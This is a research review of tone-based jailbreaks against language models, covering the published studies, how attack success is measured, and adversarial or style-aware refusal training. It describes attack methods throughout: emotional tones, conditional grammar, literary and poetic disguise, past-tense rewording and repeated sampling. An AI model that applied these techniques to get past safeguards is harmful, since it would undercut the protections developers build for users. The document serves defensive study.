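# Adversarial training and style-aware refusal tuning as defences against tone-based jailbreaks

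## Tone-based jailbreaks and the two training defences

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks disguise the request by encoding it or burying it in a story. A tone-based jailbreak changes only the tone of a harmful request, so that a model that refuses a question asked in a neutral tone answers it when the tone is frightened, flattering or curious. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested eleven such tones on sixteen models and found that they raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points.

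Developers can train a model against tone-based jailbreaks in two broad ways. In adversarial training, they collect harmful requests in many styles that the current model fails to refuse, and train it to refuse them. In style-aware refusal tuning, they choose refusal examples by style, so that the model learns either to ignore tone or to recognise manipulative framing. Either defence may make the model refuse harmless requests from people who sound upset, or make it worse at ordinary tasks.

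### How a chat model learns to refuse

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, does not teach it to refuse. That comes afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with ideal answers and adjust its parameters to make those answers more probable. Most of the pairs are ordinary requests with helpful answers, and a small share are harmful requests with refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write the loss as

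$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad \mathcal{D}=\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{general}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{safe}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the target answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The formula treats a refusal like any other answer to imitate. Lu and colleagues mixed only 1,000 refusal pairs into 20,000 ordinary ones, and two of their three models then refused over 90% of harmful test prompts. Those two models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

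The next stage is preference training or reinforcement learning, depending on the method. The model writes its own answers, and training shifts it towards those that people or a scoring model prefer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this stage. OpenAI had rewarded earlier models for correctly complying or refusing. For GPT-5, it set the reward by multiplying the answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, so a clearly harmful answer gets no reward, and a refusal gets more if it points to a safe alternative.

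A refusal learned on plain requests might fail on the same request in another tone. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) points out that no developer can write down every wording, so refusal has to generalise from a few examples per kind of harm. Training will use any feature that predicts refusal in those examples, including bluntness if nearly all the harmful ones are blunt commands.

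The best evidence for this account concerns grammar. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined the training data behind three open models and found that between 59% and 87% of user prompts, depending on the dataset and stage, ended in a command. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless commands using models' internal activations. It was about as accurate on questions, conditionals and other forms (roughly 70% in each case), although the models' willingness to answer varied widely between those forms. When they amplified an internal feature of a small model, Gemma-2 2B, that responds to imperative verbs, the model refused every harmful non-command it had previously answered. Information that a request was harmful seems to have been present in the activations whatever the grammatical form, and the form helped determine whether the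 model refused. However, 70% accuracy is modest when guessing gives 50%, so the classifier result shows only that recognition of harm did not get worse across forms. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between recognising harm and reliably refusing it in models with access to software tools.

Whether tone works the same way is not yet known. Panda and Rai suggest that models learn from human writing to help people who sound polite or vulnerable, while safety examples are mostly phrased neutrally, but they did not test this. Tone also differs from tense because a model may learn something useful about the person asking from their fear or hostility, but almost nothing from the tense they use.

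### Tone and its neighbours

Take a harmless request, "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", and change it in five ways.

| What changes | The request becomes |
|---|---|
| Tone | "I'm so scared I've ruined it. How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" |
| Paraphrase | "What removes a red wine stain from wool carpeting?" |
| Role-play | "You are head housekeeper at a grand hotel. Tell the new maid how to get red wine out of a wool carpet." |
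| Persuasion by argument | "Carpet makers print this on their labels, so there's no reason not to tell me how to get red wine out of wool." |
| Output format | "Give me a two-column table of steps for getting red wine out of a wool carpet." |

Tone is hard to separate from argument and paraphrase. A desperate plea usually hints at a reason for the request, which makes it partly an argument. Rewriting a request to change its tone can also paraphrase it. Panda and Rai used both fixed templates, which insert the original request unaltered, and free rewrites by GPT-4.1. Part of the effect of the free rewrites may therefore come from rephrasing. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated tone from wording most cleanly in *EmoRSS*, where they left each request word for word and put a statement of distress in front of it.

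Much of the literature does not make these distinctions. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven types, none of which is tone, and groups framing, persona appeals and persuasion together as "strategy-based" attacks. A defence may do well against that group overall because it blocks the role-play attacks.

### Adversarial training as a minimisation

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set it out as two nested problems. An inner search finds the change to the input that hurts the current model most, and an outer step updates the parameters to do better on it. For tone, the inner search runs over a set of styles $S$. Write $s(x)$ for request $x$ in style $s$, $r$ for a refusal, and $\ell_\theta$ for a loss that is large when the model is unlikely to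 give the target answer. The objective is then

$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{harm}}}\Big[\max_{s\in S}\,\ell_\theta\big(s(x),\,r\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{harmless}}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,\,y)\big]$$

The second term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards good answers to harmless prompts. Without it, a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Hu and colleagues use a closely related term, which penalises drift from the original model's answers on ordinary conversations. But if the harmful prompts use every emotional tone and the harmless ones are all calm, a model can do well on both terms by refusing anyone who sounds emotional.

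Taking the maximum literally is expensive. With eleven tones, each harmful prompt needs eleven versions, and the developer has to score them again as the model changes. The usual shortcut is to write the variants in advance and train on all of them with the ordinary loss, which swaps the worst case for an average:

$$\max_{s\in S}\,\ell_\theta(s(x),r)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell_\theta(s_j(x),r),\qquad s_j \text{ sampled from } S$$

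If the losses on three tones are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the worst case is 3.0 and the average is 1.1. Compared with training on the worst case, training on the average therefore puts less than half as much pressure on the model to resist the one tone that still jailbreaks it.

Klerings and colleagues rewrote the refusal examples in a mixture of grammatical forms and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. This made the model more resistant to harmful requests phrased as conditional sentences, the weakest form under command-only training, but less resistant to plain commands. The share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries fell from 85% to 8% for conditional sentences and rose from 0% to 23% for plain commands. The paper reports the drop for conditional sentences as a cut in the "worst-case" rate, but the worst rate after retraining was the 23% for plain commands. Klerings and colleagues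 attribute the rise to having fewer refusal examples in command form, while the ordinary training data still consisted largely of commands to obey.

A training objective can also fall between the average loss and the worst case. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, observe that existing methods search for a damaging version of each example but then typically average the losses over examples with equal weight. They replace that average with a term of the form $\tau\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\ell/\tau)]$. For the three losses above, this term equals 1.19 at $\tau=10$, 2.01 at $\tau=1$ and 2.89 at $\tau=0.1$, so it moves from near the average to near the maximum as $\tau$ falls. On Mistral-7B the change cut average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6% for one training method. On Llama-3-8B a variant reduced attack success to 0%,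 but its score on forty simple harmless queries fell to 65%. The formula also applies to tone-based attacks, but these percentages do not measure its effect on them, because the attacks tested were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised prompts.

Hu and colleagues argue that the larger weakness is that the inner search explores only the neighbourhood of the training prompts, which is a small part of natural language. Adversarially trained models can therefore resist elaborate optimised attacks and still comply with a harmful request written in the past tense or in another language. A change of tone seems to exploit the same sort of gap, since it also uses ordinary language and needs no optimisation. If so, what $S$ contains probably matters more than how thoroughly training searches it.

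*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a further problem that is specific to text. A model writes its answer piece by piece, so one that always opens with a stock refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests even if it never learned to stop partway through a harmful answer.

### Two meanings of "style-aware"

"Style-aware" can mean that the model makes the same decision whatever the tone (invariance) or that it treats a manipulative tone as evidence of bad intent (detection). A model trained either way should refuse a harmful request made in a pleading voice, so measuring attack success does not distinguish the two. But if the request is harmless, a model trained for invariance should answer it despite the pleading voice, while training for detection at least raises the odds of a refusal.

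The goal of invariance is a model that users cannot persuade to produce harmful content by sounding frightened, and that does not treat frightened users worse. Most adversarial training has a narrower goal. Hu and colleagues note that training against jailbreaks usually aims only at output safety, meaning no harmful content whatever the prompt, and this leaves open how the model treats harmless emotional requests. Invariance can fail if the training covered some tones and missed others, which can be tested with a style absent from the training data. Even if the training succeeds, a model that complies with a harmful request in its plain form will now comply in every tone, and a model that has learned to disregard tone may disregard a sign of real danger. Invariance is also possible without retraining. Panda and Rai used a second model to rewrite each prompt in neutral language before it reached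 the target model, and attack success fell sharply.

A detector for suspicious framing might help when a request's content alone is ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 answered a technically worded question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter one asking for the same information. A detector might also catch manipulation in wordings that nobody had trained on. But attackers can avoid the tone that triggers it, and many honest people use that tone. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and harmful requests are five times as likely as harmless ones to sound desperate. Then about one desperate-sounding request in two hundred is harmful. Tone can help decide borderline cases, but tone alone is a poor reason to refuse.

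Models may already tend to refuse harmless requests because of their tone, even without training to detect manipulation. When Miao and colleagues added distress to harmless requests, the share that got no real answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 18.2% to 21.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Both models almost never helped with harmful requests that had the same additions. This seems to conflict with Panda and Rai's finding that fear is among the most effective tones for an attacker, though differences in models, prompts and judges could all contribute. It does show that tone can increase refusals as well as reduce them. Training can make this over-refusal worse. *CHASE* (2026) describes a model that, after training against automatically discovered attacks, refused more than 70% of harmless prompts involving figures of speech, fictional characters' privacy, or games and stories, because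 fictional framing had been common in the attacks. Fictional framing differs from emotional tone, but a detector of emotional manipulation could make the same kind of mistake.

### Three measures and how researchers take them

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts, or of harmful requests tried several times, that draw a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the version with up to $K$ tries on each of $n$ requests as

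$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\,\big]$$

where $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to request $q_i$ on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful answer. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions (an LLM judge). The choice can swamp everything else. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages at 96.0% by refusal phrases and at 2.7% by an LLM judge. In many cases the target model had simply translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker.

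LLM judges also make mistakes, and the kinds of mistake they make matter when comparing tones. Panda and Rai checked their judge against human labels on 400 answers. It missed a harmful answer in 6.0% of cases, typically where the harm was rhetorical or subtly persuasive, and wrongly flagged a harmless one in 1.5%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems with the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. If answers to sad prompts express sympathy and the judge misreads it, a measured difference between tones could arise in the same way.

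Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers measure it with benign look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that share wording, topic or style with harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten look-alikes, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe contrasts to catch models that agree to everything. It sorts answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and kept the 80,000 that a panel of three models voted safe. About 1,000 of these form a hard subset, and 600 harmful prompts serve as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89), so a low ASR alone is weak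 evidence that a model distinguishes well between the two.

Miao and colleagues note that over-refusal research has mostly used emotionally neutral prompts. A defence against tone-based jailbreaks could therefore pass both suites and still refuse harmless requests from upset users. Testing for this requires harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and are written in emotional voices. It also requires a judge that counts consolation without an answer as a refusal, since a search for refusal phrases can miss such replies.

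Capability loss is a fall in a model's general performance caused by safety training. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's scores on standard benchmarks before and after the training. Klerings and colleagues used four benchmarks, covering knowledge, instruction following, common sense and school mathematics, and found no consistent drop in scores from mixing different grammatical forms into the refusal data.

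### One attempt and many

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A request that works 1% of the time has a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries, and a 98% chance in 392. Attack success rates (ASRs) measured with different numbers of tries therefore can't be compared directly. Suppose one tester tries each request once against defence A and reports an ASR of 10%, while another allows ten tries against defence B and reports 40%. If every request is equally hard, B's ASR is about 5% per try, half of A's, even though its reported ASR is four times as high.

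Requests vary in difficulty, so the average single-try success rate isn't enough to calculate the ten-try rate, or vice versa. A single-try rate of 10% corresponds to a ten-try rate of 65% if every request succeeds 10% of the time, but only 45% if half succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of requests at the first attempt and on 88% within twenty. If every request had been equally easy, the attack would have succeeded on practically all of them within twenty attempts.

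Sampling many answers to the same request can produce a high attack success rate without any change to the wording. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests in their original wording, sampled fifty answers to each at a setting that makes output highly random, and got at least one success on 83% of them, though some of the requests were not very harmful to begin with. Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers will flag at least one of twenty safe answers about a third of the time.

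An attacker who tries several tones also gets several attempts at the same request. If each of eleven tones worked on 7% of requests, independently of the others, at least one would work on 55%. Panda and Rai report much higher attack success rates for whole models than for any single tone, as expected if a request counts as broken when any tone breaks it. In a fair test of a defence against tone, the plain request therefore gets as many attempts as all its toned versions combined, and the same judge scores the responses before and after training.

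## How much tone changes refusal

Panda and Rai report the rise of up to 57 percentage points by comparing eleven attempts at a request with one. They started with 512 harmful prompts: 200 from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests; 156 from MultiJail, built to study jailbreaks in different languages; and 156 from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks found in real use. They put every prompt into eleven tones, once with their fixed templates and once with GPT-4.1's free rewrites. The tones were angry, curious, desperate, fearful, flattering, compassionate, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. Sixteen models answered each version at a temperature of 0, which removes most random variation, and GPT-4.1 labelled each answer ethical or unethical.

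The largest rise was on HarmBench, where the ASR of Llama-3.2-3B went from 7.0% on the original prompts to 62.0% with templates and 64.5% with rewrites. Llama-3.3-70B, a model more than twenty times the size, went from 10.5% to 63.0% with rewrites. Panda and Rai call the weakness "scaling-resistant", but in the Qwen2.5 family the ASR with rewrites fell from 74.0% for the smallest model to 7.0% for the largest. The ASR also rose for two commercial models, from 9.0% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 14.0% to 28.5% for Grok 4.

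### Eleven attempts against one

Single tones had a much smaller effect. Averaged over the sixteen models, the ASR on HarmBench was 13.8% for the curious tone, 13.2% for the fearful one and 2.8% for the threatening one. The average headline rate with rewrites is 36.1%, higher than for any single tone. This is possible only if a request counts as broken in the headline rate when any of the eleven tones breaks it. Panda and Rai write that "at least one linguistic style" gets past the safeguards, which fits this reading. Every headline rate on HarmBench is also a multiple of 0.5%, as expected if each of the 200 requests counts once. Rates calculated over all 2,200 toned answers would almost certainly include other decimals.

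The table gives simple averages over the sixteen models.

| Dataset | Original prompt, one attempt | Any of eleven tones, templates | Any of eleven tones, rewrites | Best single tone | Average single tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 19.8% | 28.8% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 45.4% | 48.7% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

On HarmBench, only the curious, fearful and compassionate tones beat the original prompt. Pleading (4.7%) and anger (4.4%) did worse than asking plainly. Most of the headline rise could therefore come from having eleven chances. Even the result for Llama-3.2-3B allows this reading. If every request were equally hard and the tones succeeded independently, a single-tone rate $p$ would give an any-tone rate of

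$$1-(1-p)^{11}=0.645 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 9.0\%$$

which is barely above the 7.0% for the original prompts. The true single-tone rate is probably higher, because some requests are easier than others and several tones will break the same ones. Panda and Rai give single-tone rates only as averages over models, so this can't be settled for Llama-3.2-3B.

In the JailbreakHub row, each tone on its own scores far below the original prompt, which is odd because the templates leave the original text in place. The single-tone rates may have a different denominator from the headline rates. If so, comparing one tone with one plain attempt is less reliable on the other datasets too. The interpretation of the headline rates as counting success with any tone doesn't depend on this.

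Toned versions got harmful answers to requests that the models had refused in their original form. On HarmBench, such requests made up about three quarters of the fearful tone's successes (9.7 of 13.2 points). But any rewording might have produced some of these successes. A fair control would be eleven neutral paraphrases of each request, because repeating the original eleven times at temperature 0 would give nearly the same answer each time. An attacker can try all eleven tones, so the any-tone rate is a fair measure of exposure, but a developer deciding whether to train against tone in particular needs to know how much tone adds beyond the effect of rewording.

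Using GPT-4.1 as the judge adds some uncertainty. The two human raters who checked it agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94). GPT-4.1 matched them less often than Qwen2.5-72B did, but Panda and Rai kept it because seven of the sixteen models under test were from the Qwen family. All 400 answers in the check were responses to original HarmBench prompts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 makes different mistakes on responses to toned ones. GPT-4.1 was also told to count an answer as unethical if it was offensive or biased, whether or not it would help anyone do harm. At the check's 1.5% rate of false flags, and with independent errors, judging eleven answers per request would give a perfectly safe model an any-tone rate of about 15%. The actual effect must be smaller, at least for models that mostly refuse, since Qwen2.5-72B's any-tone rate with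 templates was only 2.5%.

### Tone, grammar and wording

Changing a request's tone often changes its grammar. In Panda and Rai's printed examples, the curious, fearful, compassionate and sad rewrites turn a direct question into a more hypothetical one, while the angry and desperate rewrites keep it direct. The four hypothetical ones are also the four most effective tones on HarmBench. The hypothetical phrasing could therefore account for some of the effect attributed to tone, though one set of examples is thin evidence.

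Klerings and colleagues measured the effect of grammar without emotion. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and gave sixteen models ten tries at each version. The conditional was the most effective form for every model, raising the share of requests that succeeded at least once by 15 to 71 percentage points. In three of the eight model families, the larger model was more affected than the smaller one. Two existing defences, one of which works on the model's internal representations, did not fix the problem. If curious or fearful rewrites are usually also conditional sentences, much of their success may come from the conditional form.

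Studies that keep the request's wording unchanged avoid this confound, and they find much smaller effects on harmful answers. When Miao and colleagues put a statement of distress before harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B still gave no harmful answers, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose from zero to 0.5%. With Panda and Rai's templates, the attack success rate on HarmBench for the same Llama model rose from 2.5% to 10.5%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Miao and colleagues report the rate per answer for distress, while Panda and Rai count a success if any of eleven tones works.

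In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested more models and also left the harmful request unchanged. They put an emotional story in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a conversation. Some stories were stressful first-person accounts of events such as a hurricane or a car crash, and others were relaxing. The controls were neutral texts of similar length, including instructions for a vacuum cleaner. Across ten models and 520 harmful requests, 2.61% of answers were harmful after a stressful story and 1.58% after a neutral text. Relaxing stories made no detectable difference.

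Kuznetsov and colleagues describe this as a 65% increase in jailbreak success, which is correct but amounts to one extra harmful answer per hundred. The relative increase was largest for Qwen3-8B, where the success rate rose from 1.25% to 3.77%, and they detected no effect in GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the main tests treat all the answers as independent even though the same 520 requests recur with every story. The stories set an emotional scene but add no emotion to the user's request, so they are only an approximate test of a tone-based jailbreak.

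Emotion can also make a model more likely to refuse. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for two directions in a model's internal activations: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. It then shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the arousal direction while the model answered HarmBench requests. At moderate strength, more arousal lowered the refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%, and less arousal raised it to 93.5%. Shifts along random directions had almost no effect.

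Sun and colleagues propose that refusals depend on a few characteristic words, such as "can't", and that the model represents those words as slightly unpleasant and calm. Moving its activations towards that region makes the words more likely, and the rest of the refusal follows. To test this, they fixed the scores of 21 such words at their starting values, so that the model couldn't adjust them as it wrote. The refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

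When Sun and colleagues added negative emotional phrases to real prompts, every phrase moved the activations towards unpleasant and calm. The phrase with the largest shift increased refusal by 30%. This agrees with the rise in refusals that Miao and colleagues saw on harmless requests. It also suggests that agitated and subdued tones could have opposite effects. Panda and Rai's results don't follow that pattern. Anger, an agitated emotion, was among the least effective tones for an attacker, and sadness was more than twice as effective. This may be because models also treat hostility as a sign of bad intent, or because the grammar of the rewrites matters more than their emotion.

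In the two studies that measured it per answer, adding emotion to an otherwise unchanged request changed the rate of harmful answers by about one percentage point or less on average. The large effects appear when the attacker also rewords the request or gets many attempts. Individual models can still be much more sensitive than average, and Llama-3.2-3B may be one of them.

### Rewriting the prompt in neutral language

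Panda and Rai tested only one defence, the neutral-language rewrite by GPT-4.1. The table compares average rates for the original prompts, the toned rewrites and the neutralised versions.

| Dataset | Original | Toned rewrites | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

Panda and Rai argue that these falls are causal evidence that style itself, and not incidental paraphrasing, drives much of the jailbreaks' success. The JailbreakHub results weaken that argument. On that dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR was 49.4% on the original prompts, 60.9% on the toned rewrites and 7.0% after neutralising. If the defence had removed only the added tone, the rate should have returned to roughly 49%. It probably fell much further because JailbreakHub prompts already contain manipulative framing that people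 wrote to get past refusals, and a rewriter that produces a short neutral question removes that too. The rewriter might also soften the request itself. Either effect would lower the ASR without being evidence about tone.

HarmBench is a better test because its original prompts are mostly plain requests, and there the average rate did return to about its starting point. How to interpret this depends on how many neutralised versions of each request the models received, which Panda and Rai do not specify. If they neutralised all eleven toned rewrites and counted a success on any of them, the defence supplies the missing control, because at least one of eleven neutral paraphrases succeeded for 11.0% of requests, compared with 36.1% for the toned rewrites. That would be good evidence that tone, or the grammar that comes with it, has an effect. If they counted one neutralised version per request,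 the 11.0% should be compared with the 7.4% average for a single tone, and the defence shows no benefit per attempt.

Neutralising also only partly reversed the rise for Llama-3.2-3B, whose ASR had risen most. Its ASR on HarmBench fell from 64.5% to 21.0%, still three times its original rate. The test was easy in one respect, because GPT-4.1 was neutralising toned prompts it had written itself. Prompts written by a person, or by an attacker who knew about the rewriter and put the manipulation into the substance of the request, might be harder to neutralise.

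Panda and Rai tested the defence only on harmful prompts, so its effect on ordinary users is unknown. Like a model trained to ignore tone, the target model should treat frightened users no worse than calm ones, but it could miss distress that ought to change its answer, for example in a medical question. The defence also needs an extra call to a second model for every message.

Panda and Rai say they did not address adversarial training, style-aware refusal tuning, or attackers who adapt. Their results can help a developer choose which tones to train on, but they provide no evidence that such training works.

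### Literary disguise in newer models

Most of Panda and Rai's sixteen models were small or already old by 2026. The broadest evidence in this report on more recent models concerns literary style. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, used a model to disguise harmful requests from a public safety benchmark in five literary or scholarly styles, such as a theological debate or a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each disguised prompt also included an interpretive task that the tested model could do well only by recovering the harmful content. They tested 31 models that were current in spring 2026.

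The attack success rate (ASR) was 3.8% for the original requests and about 55% for the disguised ones, ranging from 36.8% for the weakest style to 64.7% for the strongest. These are shares of individual answers, so extra attempts cannot explain the gap between original and disguised requests. The ASR on disguised requests was 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30.2% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This spread suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce this weakness, although the benchmark does not show what the developers of the more resistant models did differently.

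The judging probably inflates the gap somewhat. Three models labelled each answer by majority vote, with instructions to mark uncertain cases as unsafe. Refusals are rarely hard to label, but essays interpreting a disguised harmful text often are, so the rule should raise the unsafe rate more for disguised texts than for the originals. This effect is unlikely to account for most of a 51-point difference.

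Literary disguise hides the request and changes the task, whereas a tone-based jailbreak leaves the request visible. Three models appear in both this benchmark and the study by Kuznetsov and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Rise in ASR after a stressful story | ASR under literary disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 points | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.0 points | 54.2% |
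| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9 points | 81.0% |

The two studies used different requests and judges, and the first two rises in the table were not statistically significant. Still, the difference between their results is too large to safely read the 55% as an estimate of tone's effect. The result from Galisai and colleagues is more useful as a general warning that refusal in recent models still depends on the form of a request. Grammar, persuasion techniques and formats such as lists also affect refusal.

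In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied why an unusual style might weaken refusal in one model, Qwen3-14B. The attack success rate (ASR) was 10.4% on about 1,200 harmful requests in prose and 46.9% on the same requests as poems. They then added or removed poetic devices one at a time in 30 pairs of prompts. No single device was responsible for the increase. Each change altered the outcome in about 16% of cases on average, sometimes towards compliance and sometimes towards refusal. They report no comparison with arbitrary edits of the same size, so some of those changes in outcome may just reflect requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

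Vocabulary mattered more. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers, but in all seven cases the rhyme had displaced words that usually signal harm. Putting explicit harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose consistently changed the outcomes. Swapping in moderately neutral words did not. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that these jailbreaks combine accumulated stylistic oddities with the loss of words that the model learned to refuse.

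They also tested whether the model fails to detect the poetic form. Using a summary of the model's attention patterns (how strongly it draws on different parts of the prompt as it writes), a simple classifier could tell poetry from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Predicting whether an answer would be harmful was much harder, with about 66% accuracy. So the model contains information about the form, but that information seems largely separate from whatever decides refusal. The 98.5% figure is less impressive because the poems were over three times as long as the prose and differed in punctuation, which was one of the classifier's strongest clues. The lower accuracy for harmful answers may mean only that the decision to refuse happens outside attention, as the researchers suggest.

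If this account holds for tone, templates should be weaker than free rewrites, because a template keeps every harmful word, whereas a rewrite can soften some of them. Panda and Rai's averages are lower for templates on all three datasets, most clearly on HarmBench (19.8% for templates and 36.1% for rewrites). Rewrites can also change the grammar, which could explain the same difference, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Either way, a developer who builds refusal examples only by attaching emotional sentences to unchanged harmful requests would leave out the more effective form of the attack. The training set would also need requests whose wording and grammar had changed along with their tone.

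## Fine-tuning refusals on past-tense requests

When one form of request gets past a model's refusals, the simplest remedy is to add examples of the model refusing such requests to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran an early controlled test of this remedy in 2024, using tense instead of tone. Their attack rephrases a request for instructions as a question about how people did something in the past. A harmless example is changing "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" to "How did people get red wine out of wool carpets?"

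They started with JBB-Behaviors, a public list of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote up to twenty past-tense versions of each request, and the attack counted as a success if any version got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ASR against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0% for direct requests and 74% for past-tense ones. Some of that gap may come from the extra attempts, since Nguyen and colleagues reached an ASR of 50% with an LLM judge by sampling 100 answers to each unchanged request. The comparisons between trained models below avoid this problem because every model was tested with twenty attempts.

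### Four training mixes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion picked 50 of the 100 behaviours at random and wrote 394 past-tense versions of them, about eight each. They paired every version with the same one-sentence apology, mixed in ordinary conversations from a public dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the result. They tested the model on the other 50 behaviours and measured over-refusal with 100 harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful behaviours.

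All four mixes contained the same 394 refusals and differed only in their number of ordinary conversations, so the size of each mix is 394 divided by its refusal share. The 2% mix, for example, had 394 / 0.02 = 19,700 examples.

| Refusal share | Total examples | Ordinary conversations | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,700 | 19,306 | 24% | 6% |
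| 5% | 7,880 | 7,486 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,940 | 3,546 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 1,313 | 919 | 0% | 61% |

The 2% mix cut the ASR by 50 points and added only 3 points of over-refusal. Moving from 2% to 5% removed the remaining 24 points of ASR but added 16 points of over-refusal. Going past 5% could not lower the measured ASR any further, and over-refusal nearly tripled. The 2% ASR in the 10% mix is one successful request out of 50. Even zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, so the test can't rank the last three mixes on safety.

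The later rows have a higher share of refusals because they use the same set of refusals with fewer ordinary conversations. There were about 49 ordinary conversations per refusal in the 2% mix, 19 in the 5% mix and just over two in the 30% mix. The experiment therefore measures how much ordinary conversation it takes to keep the model from refusing harmless requests, and how much weakens the defence. It doesn't test a larger or more varied set of refusals at the same share. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. They also point out that the 2% mix already beat Llama-3 8B on both measures, which were an ASR of 27% and an over-refusal rate of 19% for that model.

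The judge matters most for the 2% mix, whose ASR was 10% according to Llama-3 70B and 38% according to a search for refusal phrases. For mixes of 5% or more, all three judges put the ASR at 2% or less. The untrained model's figures include odd percentages, which 50 requests can't produce, so its 74% probably covers all 100 behaviours. Its rate on the 50 test behaviours alone could differ somewhat.

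### What the model learned

The refusals transferred to requests outside the training set. With the 5% mix, the GPT-4 judge found no harmful answers in 1,000 past-tense attempts on the 50 test behaviours. The training also did little harm to refusals of direct requests, for which the ASR stayed at 0% in three of the mixes and was 2% in the most diluted one.

Klerings and colleagues' training somewhat reduced resistance to plain commands, apparently because they rewrote existing refusal examples, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion added new ones to a model that had already finished its refusal training. A developer working on tone should probably add refusals of toned requests and keep the refusals of plain ones.

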